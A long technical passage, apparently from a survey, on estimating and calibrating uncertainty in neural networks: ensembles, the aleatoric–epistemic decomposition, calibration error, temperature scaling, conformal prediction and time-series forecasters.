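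BatchEnsemble saves memory but not computation. Its members share one weight matrix, and each member rescales the entries using its own two vectors. For a 100-by-100 layer, each member adds only 200 numbers, so four members need 10,800 instead of 40,000. But the multiplication with the large matrix must still be repeated for each member.

In a third design, the models share every layer except the output layer. Klein tested a version with ten output heads that he had helped to develop. Heads that use the same features might learn nearly the same function, so its training loss includes a term that pushes their predictions apart on unlabelled inputs unlike the training data. The result depends on which inputs the designer chooses and how much weight the term has.

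### Splitting the total into two parts

With several predictions for one input, standard formulas divide the total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. For classifiers the formula uses entropy H:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + epistemic part

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. The epistemic part is what remains, and it equals the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes it as how much the predictions would change if the correct parameters were known. With base-2 logarithms, the results are in bits:

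| Probability of "cat" from two members | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both of the top rows, but the decomposition tells them apart.

For regressors, each member m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the formula uses variances:

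total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of the μₘ

Suppose three ensemble members predict means of 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average variance, which is 1. The epistemic part is the variance of the means. They lie 2, 0 and 2 away from their average of 12, so this variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67. The total is 3.67. If all three members had predicted a mean of 12, the total would have been 1.

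*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats a published objection that mutual information, used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, is not highest under complete ignorance. If every bias of a coin from 0 to 100% is equally plausible, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, it is 1 bit, even though much more is known about the coin.

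### Whether the two parts can be separated in practice

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates these formulas return may not measure different things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy formula to 12 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The methods included deep ensembles, MC dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation. For every method, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so images with a high aleatoric estimate tended to have a high epistemic one too.

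Some of the correlation between aleatoric and epistemic scores is genuine. Ambiguous images are less common in ImageNet, so networks also have less training data for them. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 when they used an ordinary classifier for the aleatoric score and Mahalanobis distance for the epistemic score.

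The cause is partly mathematical. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are impossible when an ensemble has few members. For two classes, the paper proves that, at a given low total uncertainty, the epistemic part is largest when all members but one are completely certain of the same class. If two members give "cat" probabilities of 100% and 90%, the average is 95%, the total uncertainty is 0.29 bits and the aleatoric part is 0.23 bits. The epistemic share is then 18%, the largest possible for two members at that total. When a two-member ensemble is confident, the decomposition therefore assigns most of its uncertainty to noise, whatever the real cause. With ten members, the epistemic share could reach 65% at the same total.

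This matters more for large networks, because they tend to be more confident. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share fell to about 20% as the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, even though both accuracy and detection of unfamiliar images improved. The aleatoric score was often better than the epistemic score at detecting unfamiliar images, although the epistemic score is the one meant for that task. Adding ensemble members raised the epistemic share. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that geometry is the whole explanation. They also cite the hypothesis that a large network already averages over many smaller ones internally, which would leave less disagreement between separately trained copies.

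The regression results are more encouraging. Wizgall, Mucsányi and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from known distributions, so they could calculate the true uncertainty. True aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had an average rank correlation of 0.42 when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of the functions that remained plausible given the data. The correlations between the estimates were 0.36 for deep ensembles, 0.40 for Laplace and 0.50 for MC dropout. By this measure, the estimates were hardly more entangled than the true values, and the researchers conclude that the problem is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested.

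The two findings are compatible because one concerns classifiers and the other regressors. A mean-variance network has separate outputs for its prediction and its noise, whereas a classifier's probabilities have to express both. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) likewise attributes the correlation to deriving both parts from one predictive distribution. It trains a separate output for each part, one to predict errors and the other to predict disagreement between human annotators, and reports much lower correlations. This approach needs training data with several labels per example.

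### When every member makes the same mistake

Disagreement among ensemble members reveals only errors they don't share. The members usually have the same architecture, training data and loss, so they can also share a bias. Suppose the truth is y = x², the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every member can only fit a straight line. With enough data, they all learn a line very close to y = x − 1/6. At x = 2 they all predict about 1.83, while the true value is 4. The variance of their predicted means is almost zero, even though each prediction is off by about 2.17.

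For squared error, Wizgall and colleagues define the true epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the plausible functions plus the squared distance between the model's prediction and the average of those functions. If the plausible functions have a mean of 10 and a variance of 1 at some input, and an ensemble predicts 13, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 + 3² = 10. Disagreement among the ensemble's members is at best an estimate of the variance of 1, and leaves out the squared distance of 9. All 17 methods they tested matched the variance term better than the full epistemic uncertainty.

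Mixing architectures or training sets can make ensemble members less alike, but it can't remove an error that all the training data contain. If a badly calibrated instrument made every wind speed in the training data 2 m/s too low, the predictions of all the members will share that offset.

### Credal sets

Averaging the members' predictions hides how much they disagree. A credal set instead keeps a set of probability distributions, usually every mixture of the members' predictions. If three members give "cat" 55%, 70% and 90%, the set includes every probability from 55% to 90%. The width of this range, here 35 percentage points, can serve as the epistemic score, as it does in Manchingal (2025), *Epistemic Deep Learning*. A monitor could also accept "cat" only if the lower limit, here 55%, is high enough.

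A credal set contains probability distributions, whereas a prediction set contains possible answers. The credal set doesn't depend on how many ensemble members give each probability. If nine members give 60% and one gives 95%, the average is 63.5% but the set runs from 60% to 95%. This is cautious, but it lets one badly trained member determine the uncertainty score. If the members share a mistake, the set is narrow and misses the correct probability. In the selective-prediction benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, how the ensemble was built seemed to matter more than whether its output was a credal set or a distribution.

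### Choosing under a compute limit

The table compares the methods with a single ordinary network. The computation figures for deep ensembles, MC dropout, packed ensembles and BatchEnsemble are ratios from Lafage, Laurent and colleagues' (2025) benchmark in *Torch-Uncertainty*, a software library for uncertainty estimation. The other entries follow from how the methods work.

| Method | Training | Weights to store | Computation per prediction |
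|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 4 networks | 4× | 4.0× |
| MC dropout, 10 passes | 1 network | 1× | 10.0× |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 network, then a curvature estimate | 1× plus a covariance matrix | slightly above 1× |
| Packed ensemble, 4 members | 1 network | about 1× | 1.01× |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 1 network with shared weights | slightly above 1× | 4.0× |

MC dropout takes little compute to train and little storage, but the compute needed to run it depends on the number of passes. Ten passes take two and a half times as much compute as a four-member ensemble here, whereas *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* reports that a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long as its MC dropout model. A comparison of the two methods' running requirements means little unless it includes the number of passes and whether they ran as a batch.

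Klein measured delays in milliseconds per batch on two embedded processors, after tuning the code for each. The image classifier processed batches of 128 images, and the sine-curve regressor processed batches of 1,000 inputs.

| Task and processor | Single network | Ten heads on a shared network | Ten-member deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, Cortex-A72 | 8.17 | 7.94 | 81.69 |
| Image classifier, Cortex-A76 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 25.49 |
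| Sine-curve regressor, Cortex-A72 | 0.99 | 2.93 | 9.92 |
| Sine-curve regressor, Cortex-A76 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 4.58 |

The ensemble takes ten times as long as the single network in every row because its members run in sequence. Ten heads add almost no work to the image classifier, where they account for 2.7% of the operations, but they triple the work of the tiny regressor. Ten heads took 7.94 milliseconds, slightly less than one head, so small differences in these timings aren't meaningful.

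The delay a system can tolerate limits the number of passes. A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so a network that takes 10 milliseconds can run at most three times, with little time left for anything else. If time and memory allow, a deep ensemble is the natural choice because its members are independent and need no special training. If memory is short but time is not, BatchEnsemble or MC dropout fits better. If there is time for only one pass, the options are a packed ensemble, several heads on a shared network, a last-layer Laplace approximation or a single-network score.

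More computation doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In tests by Wizgall and colleagues, a version of SNGP, which needs only one network, was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to the true uncertainty, ahead of the deep ensembles. The tests used small networks on tables of numbers, so the result may not hold for camera images.

Even a small ensemble may not fit in a microcontroller's memory. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty monitors on two boards, the smaller with only tens of kilobytes of working memory. Several competing methods ran out of memory on the smaller board when classifying photographs. The paper's own monitor runs the network once per input and compares its outputs over successive inputs. It was typically 50% to 60% smaller and 30% to 45% faster than deep ensembles and a lighter variant that takes predictions from intermediate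 layers.

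## Correcting the estimates on held-out data

The uncertainty estimates from any of these methods can be systematically too high or too low. Engineers correct them with held-out data, which are labelled examples not used to train the network. The correction often adjusts a single number and doesn't change the network's weights, so it needs far less data than training does.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

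A reliability diagram compares a classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, with its accuracy. Engineers sort held-out predictions into confidence bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plot the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

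The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. One classifier in the opening section assigned 99.9% confidence to its predictions on 800 inputs and was right on 99% of them. It assigned 90% confidence on another 200 inputs and was right on 54%. Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 36, or 7.9 percentage points, although a threshold on its confidence flagged 92 of its 100 errors.

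The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a classifier reports 82% confidence on 100 inputs and gets 72 right, then reports 88% on another 100 and gets 98 right. In a single bin from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With a boundary at 85%, it is 10 points. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can make the calibration error look smaller but never larger. It also shows that quadrupling the number of bins halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

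Narrow bins have the opposite problem because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 25 predictions at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about 6 points on average. With 2,500 predictions in the bin, the average gap is 0.6 points. The ECE adds up absolute gaps, so these chance deviations raise it instead of canceling out.

The effect of the number of bins on the expected calibration error (ECE) varies between tasks. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examines the confidence that the language model GPT-5.2 states for its answers to exam questions. The ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the stated confidences took one of a few values, such as 95 and 100. In image segmentation, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports only small changes for most methods between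 20 and 50 bins, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. Anyone who compares two classifiers by ECE should therefore repeat the comparison with several bin counts.

### Stated and observed coverage for regressors

Regression has no agreed equivalent of the ECE, according to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025). A common check compares the stated and observed coverage of prediction intervals at several levels. For example, 90% intervals should contain 90% of held-out outcomes. Choi and colleagues measure the share of errors within one, two and three stated standard deviations, which would be 68%, 95% and 99.7% for a normal distribution. A regressor can always raise its coverage by widening its intervals, so coverage is of little use without the interval widths.

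Coverage can also look right when the predicted uncertainty is pure noise, with no information about the errors. Suppose a regressor's errors always have a standard deviation of 2, but it predicts 1 or 3 at random. Its 90% intervals contain only 79% of outcomes. Widening them all by 56% raises the average to 90%, but coverage is 80% where the predicted standard deviation was 1 and nearly 100% where it was 3.

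Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, constructed a forecaster with a random spread that passes the coverage check at every level. They propose grouping predictions by their stated standard deviation and comparing it with the actual error in each group:

ENCE = average over groups of |stated − actual| / stated

"Stated" is the square root of the average stated variance, and "actual" is the root mean squared error. After widening, the random regressor's stated error is 1.56 in one group and 4.68 in the other, while the actual error is 2 in both, so its expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) is 43%. A regressor with a correct stated error of 2 for every input has an ENCE of zero, but it can't flag anything because its uncertainty never changes. Levi and colleagues therefore also measure how much the stated standard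 deviation varies between inputs.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. Logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 88%. A temperature of 2 turns them into 1 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 73%, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 4 and 0 and raises it to 98%. Engineers choose the T that maximizes the average log probability of the held-out examples' true classes.

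*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that there is a single best temperature if the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen when the held-out set is small, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so fitting the temperature pushes every prediction towards 100% confidence. One remedy the paper mentions is to forbid temperatures below 1, but that would also prevent engineers from correcting an underconfident network. Another is to regularise the fit slightly.

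Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change which one is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro show that no other linear correction of the logits has this property.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the deep networks of the time were overconfident, unlike the small networks of a decade earlier. After a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.5%. With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and the researchers had only 5,000 held-out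 images to fit them.

### Underconfidence in newer networks

Many newer networks have the opposite problem. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent image classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet and found all three underconfident. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports mild underconfidence in two older designs trained to classify brain scans, with a fitted temperature of 0.62 on average. Temperature scaling works in this direction too:

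| Network and task | Error before correction | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 (2017) | overconfident | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet (2025) | underconfident | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision Transformer, brain scans (2026) | underconfident | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| ResNet-50, brain scans (2026) | underconfident | 7.2% | 1.6% |

Underconfidence causes unnecessary rejections when a monitor rejects predictions with an estimated error probability above 5%, but it can also act as a safety margin. Hekler and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet test images with fog, blur and other effects at five strengths. Corruption raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network. This made overconfidence worse in the older networks but cancelled some of the underconfidence in the newer ones, so the newer networks' ECE fell even as they made more mistakes.

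Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes that margin. At the two highest corruption levels, it raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points. The older ResNet and Vision Transformer still benefited from temperature scaling on two naturally collected sets of shifted images, though less on the harder set.

*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a similar failure with chest X-rays. Temperatures fitted on one dataset were between 0.75 and 0.82, which indicated underconfidence. On a different X-ray dataset, the same temperatures did not consistently improve the ECE, and they increased confidence in wrong predictions. The increase was inevitable because, with two classes, a temperature below 1 moves every probability away from 50%. More errors can then pass a fixed confidence threshold.

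Engineers can't assume that a recent network is underconfident either. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin images, corruption increased both the classification error and the ECE, as it had in older networks. The researchers attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge collections of similar images. Engineers therefore have to fit the temperature on held-out data for the actual task.

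### Why recalibration may not help a monitor

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the difference d between the logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|d| / T))

Confidence increases with |d| at any temperature, so temperature scaling does not change how the inputs rank by confidence. A monitor that rejects the least confident 10% of predictions therefore rejects the same ones before and after scaling. Scaling helps only if the monitor's threshold is a specified probability.

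With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order of outputs ranked by confidence. Logits of 1, 0 and −10 give a confidence of 73%, slightly more than the 71% from logits of 1.6, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the confidences become 88% and 92%, which reverses the order. But fitting the temperature does not optimize the order, so any improvement is incidental. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a case where temperature scaling failed, and explains that rescaling cannot create a signal separating right from wrong answers where none exists.

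### Scaling the standard deviation

For a regressor, the corresponding correction multiplies every stated standard deviation σ by one factor s and leaves the predictions unchanged. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) derives the best factor for a normal distribution:

s = √( average of (y − μ)² / σ² )

Suppose four held-out errors are 1, 1, 3 and 5 times their stated standard deviations. The squared ratios average 36/4 = 9, so the factor s is 3. Without the last example, s would be 1.9. When there are few held-out examples, a few large errors can strongly affect s.

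Scaling is particularly important for Monte Carlo dropout because its spread has not been fitted to actual errors. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared dropout with a deep ensemble and a Gaussian-process method on networks that replace slow engineering simulations. In their car-aerodynamics test, rescaling on validation data brought the coverage of all three methods close to the stated level for new cars of familiar types. The researchers caution that calibration, a useful ranking of errors and a response to unfamiliar shapes are separate properties, and that the best method depended on which one they measured.

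Multiplying every σ by the same factor does not change their order. *Can bin-wise scaling improve consistency and adaptivity of prediction uncertainty* (2023) notes that uniform scaling can always correct calibration on average, but that each uncertainty level can be made to match its errors only if the uncertainties already correlate with the errors. A single factor also cannot correct the shape of the distribution, so the intervals may have the right coverage at one confidence level but not at another.

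### Split conformal prediction

Neither scaling method guarantees any particular coverage. Split conformal prediction does, for any network and any distribution of errors. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Train the network on part of the labelled data and hold out the other n examples.
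2. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher when an outcome fits the prediction less well, and compute it for every held-out example.
3. For a coverage of 1 − α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is no higher than q.

With 99 held-out scores and a target of 90%, the position is 0.9 × 100, so q is the 90th smallest score.

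A regressor can use the absolute error as its score. If the wind forecaster's 90th smallest error is 1.6 m/s, a forecast of 8 m/s gets the interval from 6.4 to 9.6 m/s. A classifier can use one minus the probability it gave to the true class. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 28%. The photograph with 55% on "cat" and 40% on "dog" gets {cat, dog}, and one with 95% on "cat" gets {cat}.

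The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Because the network was trained on other data, the scores of the 99 held-out examples and the new one are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 90th smallest held-out score when its rank is between 91 and 100, which has a 10% probability. The interval or set therefore has a 90% probability of containing the truth.

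The argument holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated. A poor network has larger errors, so its intervals are wider. But a higher coverage target requires more held-out examples. With eight scores and a target of 90%, the formula selects the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the only valid interval is infinitely wide. A target of 99% requires at least 99 scores.

The 90% is also an average over possible held-out sets. If the examples are independent, the coverage from one set of 99 has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could occasionally fall to 85%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point. Time-ordered data usually break exchangeability and need modified methods.

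### Conformalized quantile regression

When the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, so the width can't show which forecasts are less reliable. Conformalized quantile regression starts instead from a network that outputs a lower quantile L and an upper quantile U for each input. Its nonconformity score is the distance by which the outcome y falls outside that interval:

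score = max(L − y, y − U)

If the network's interval is 6 to 10, an outcome of 11 has a score of 1. An outcome of 9 has a score of −1, because it lies inside the interval, 1 unit from the nearer end. The engineer again finds q at the position given by the formula and outputs the interval from L − q to U + q. If q is 0.5, an original interval from 3 to 12 becomes 2.5 to 12.5. If q is negative, the original intervals were wider than necessary and the correction shrinks them.

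The new intervals are still wide where the network predicts large errors and narrow elsewhere, and they have the conformal guarantee. The correction changes every width by the same amount, 2q, so it preserves the order of the widths as long as no interval shrinks to zero width. Dividing the absolute error by σ gives another adaptive score, with intervals of μ ± qσ. This correction multiplies every σ by the same number, so it also preserves the order.

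### Coverage for separate groups

Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases, so its intervals can still be unreliable in one kind of weather. For example, if 80% of cases occur in clear weather and 20% in rain, intervals with 95% coverage in clear weather and 70% in rain have 90% coverage overall.

Group-wise calibration fixes this by computing a separate q for each group from that group's held-out examples, so each group has its own 90% guarantee. In this example, the intervals become wider in rain and narrower in clear weather. The guarantees also hold when the share of rainy cases changes. If it rises to half, average coverage falls to 82.5% with a single q but remains 90% with separate values.

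The system must be able to identify each new input's group when it makes the prediction, for example from a rain sensor. Each group also needs enough labelled examples. If a condition appears in one image out of 1,000, collecting 99 examples takes about 99,000 images. Each group's q becomes less reliable as the groups get smaller, so dividing the data further does not solve the problem.

The groups can also be the true classes. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), classifiers of clinical conditions had much higher calibration error for patients with the condition than for those without it, whatever the number of bins, which is a reason to check the classes separately. The true class of a new patient is unknown, so the conformal version tests each possible class against that class's own q and includes those that pass.

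### Weighting for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for this by giving more weight to held-out examples whose inputs are more common in deployment. Each example's weight is the probability density of its input in deployment divided by the density in the held-out data.

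Suppose 80 of 100 held-out examples are from clear weather and 20 from rain, but the two are equally common in deployment. Each clear example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each rain example gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The new input is included with its own weight and an infinite score, because its true score is unknown. The cutoff q is the smallest score for which the examples scoring at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. Uneven weights reduce precision, so these 100 examples give about the same precision as 64 equally weighted ones.

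This method needs the ratio of the two densities. For weather, it can come from a forecast or a log. For camera images, engineers would have to estimate it, for instance by training a classifier to tell held-out images from deployment images. This requires no labels for the deployment images, but errors in the ratio weaken the guarantee. Weighting cannot help if the held-out data contain no fog, or if ice on the wind sensor changes the relation between its readings and the true wind speed. Even with the correct ratio, coverage is an average over the new mix, so it may remain below 90% in rain and above 90% in clear weather.

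### Set size and interval width as uncertainty scores

Hofman and colleagues include prediction set size among the uncertainty scores in their library, but it is a coarse measure for a classifier. If a classifier is right on 95% of inputs and the target coverage is 90%, most sets will contain a single class, so set size can't distinguish between those inputs. The class probabilities used to build the sets can still rank them by uncertainty.

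A small set doesn't always mean the model is certain. With a cutoff of 28%, an image with four classes at 25% each gets an empty set, which a monitor should treat as highly uncertain. And if a network gives a wrong class 99% confidence on an unfamiliar image, the set will contain only that class. The conformal guarantee doesn't prevent this, because such an image is not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

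Interval width is a finer score if it varies between inputs. But the conformal correction doesn't change the order of the widths, so corrected widths are exactly as useful for finding errors as uncorrected ones. The correction is useful when the limit on width has a physical meaning, such as "reject the forecast if its 90% interval is wider than 5 m/s".

Once a monitor rejects the wide intervals, the guarantee no longer applies to the intervals it accepts. Coverage could be 87% among the 70% of predictions that it accepts and 97% among the rest, for an average of 90%. If the acceptance rule was fixed in advance, engineers can restore the guarantee by computing q only from held-out examples that the monitor would accept.

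## Uncertainty for time series and successive frames

The time order of forecasts and video frames affects both the uncertainty estimate and its correction. A forecasting model has to estimate uncertainty for several future steps at once. Errors at neighbouring steps tend to be correlated, and conditions drift, so past errors can be a poor guide to current ones. Successive frames also help, because they show the same object several times.

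### How forecasters express uncertainty

A forecaster takes a stretch of past values and predicts the next H values, where H is the horizon. Many recent forecasters are pretrained. They learn from a large collection of series from different fields, and engineers then apply them to a new series without further training. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) sorts these models by the form of their output:

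| Output | How to get an interval for one step | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of a distribution, such as a Student's t | use the distribution's formula, or draw samples | Lag-Llama, Toto 1.0 |
| Probabilities for fixed ranges of values | add up the probabilities, starting from the lowest range | Chronos-T5, TabPFN-TS |
| Quantiles | take a low and a high quantile | Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0 |
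| Sampled future paths | sort the sampled values at that step | Sundial, TimeDiT |

Quantile models usually predict only the quantiles they were trained on, so a model with quantiles from 10% to 90% can give an 80% interval but not a 95% one. Some pretrained forecasters, including Timer-XL and IBM's TTM, output a single number per step with no uncertainty estimate, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026).

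Forecast uncertainty normally grows with the horizon. If every step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of 2 after four steps and 4 after sixteen. The growth levels off in a series that returns to its average. For example, if each deviation from the average halves at every step, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.15.

Some models lose this growth when they forecast further ahead than one pass allows. They add their own forecasts to the past values and run again. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, explain that Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM feed back only the median or mean, so the next pass treats a forecast as an observation. If a model forecast the first series above in this way, one step at a time, its 90% interval would stay at ±1.64 units and contain only 32% of outcomes by the sixteenth step. Moirai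 2.0 avoids this by continuing a separate forecast from each quantile, and Toto by sampling many complete paths. Both approaches preserve more of the uncertainty but need many forecasts per step instead of one.

### Intervals for single steps and for whole paths

Prediction intervals that are correct for each time step can contain the whole path less often than the stated rate. Suppose each of 12 monthly forecasts has an interval that contains the true value 90% of the time. If misses are independent, all 12 intervals contain the true values only 28% of the time (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28). If the misses always happen together, the rate is 90%. If they are spread out so that every path has at least one, the rate is zero.

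Safety questions often concern a whole period, such as whether a temperature will exceed its limit at any time in the next 12 hours. If the chance is 5% in each hour, the chance of at least one violation is between 5% and 60%, depending on how the errors in different hours are related. A model that samples whole temperature paths can estimate this chance directly as the share of paths that cross the limit, provided its samples reproduce that relationship.

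The Bonferroni correction works for any kind of dependence between steps. It divides the allowed miss rate among the steps, so a 90% guarantee over 12 steps needs intervals with 99.2% coverage at each. With normally distributed errors, these are 60% wider than 90% intervals. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) applies the correction to a collection of separate series, treating each as one exchangeable unit. Finite intervals for the 12-step guarantee then require at least 119 held-out series, compared with nine for a single step.

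### Measured calibration of pretrained forecasters

Adler and colleagues tested five pretrained forecasters on six datasets, including glucose readings, product sales and crime counts. For each predicted quantile from 10% to 90%, they compared the stated level with the share of outcomes that fell below the predicted value, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was close to or below 5 percentage points, except on a difficult dataset of patent counts. The older methods ARIMA and N-BEATS, trained separately on each dataset, generally did worse. The pretrained models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident.

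An average gap of 5 points can lower an interval's coverage by 10 points. If 15% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile and 85% fall below the 90% quantile, the 80% interval contains only 70% of outcomes.

Newer measurements do show overconfidence. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), the 80% intervals of every pretrained model covered less than 80% of outcomes, with Moirai 2 lowest at 71%. Three automatic classical methods covered more than 80%, one of them 89%. In *Pythia* (2026), which used 1.19 million outcomes, the smallest model covered about 75% and the next size up covered 71% to 72%, so the larger model was more overconfident. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026), Chronos was better calibrated than an overconfident deep-learning baseline, but beating a weak baseline doesn't show that its intervals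 are good enough for a monitor.

Average coverage also doesn't show when observations fall outside the prediction intervals. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) tests Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on daily bicycle rentals. Over windows of 100 consecutive forecasts, the coverage of the 80% intervals rose and fell with the seasons and dropped below 60% in some periods.

Pooling the steps of a forecast can hide errors in the same way. Suppose 95% of outcomes fall below the 90% quantile at the first step and 85% do at the last. The share pooled over these two steps is 90%, so the errors cancel. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that the pooled error cannot exceed the average of the errors at each step. It also tests isotonic recalibration, a common correction that fits a rising curve from stated to observed probabilities.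 The correction, fitted on the earliest 20% of the forecasts, reduced the average error per step for 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, with the largest gains where calibration had been worst. Because it did not help the rest, a team that recalibrates such a forecaster still has to check it on later data.

### Why dependence and drift break the conformal guarantee

Split conformal prediction needs exchangeable examples, and a time series usually isn't exchangeable. Stocker and colleagues distinguish two causes, which are dependence between examples, as when a hot day tends to follow a hot day, and a change in the distribution. In their example of the second, a website's traffic triples after a viral video, and error sizes from January to November don't indicate how large the errors will be in December.

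Stocker and colleagues prove that ordinary split conformal prediction loses only a little coverage on dependent data if the series is stable and the dependence fades quickly. Drift is more serious. For example, if the held-out errors come from calm weather and have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the 90% interval is about ±1.64 m/s. When the standard deviation doubles in a storm, that interval contains only 59% of outcomes, even if the forecasts are still right on average.

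### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the width of the intervals in response to recent misses. It keeps a working miss rate αₜ and builds each interval with coverage 1 − αₜ. After the true value arrives, it updates the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. If the level starts at 0.1, one miss lowers it to 0.055, and the next interval is built for 94.5% coverage. A second miss in a row lowers the level to 0.01, and a third takes it below zero, which makes the interval infinitely wide.

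These updates guarantee the long-run miss rate for any sequence of data. When the working level is zero or less, the interval contains every possible value, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. When the level is 1 or more, the interval is empty, so the next result is a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −0.05 and 1.05. Since each excess miss changes the level by a fixed amount, the number of misses after T steps can differ from 0.1 × T by at most 19. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is between 8.1% and 11.9%.

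This guarantee does not apply to any particular interval, so a method could meet it by giving infinite intervals nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time.

The main problem for a safety monitor is delay, because ACI widens the interval only after the true value is known and lies outside the previous interval. With forecasts 12 hours ahead, the first error is detected 12 hours after the forecast was made, and by then the system may have acted on many other bad forecasts. If the true values never become available during operation, ACI cannot adapt at all.

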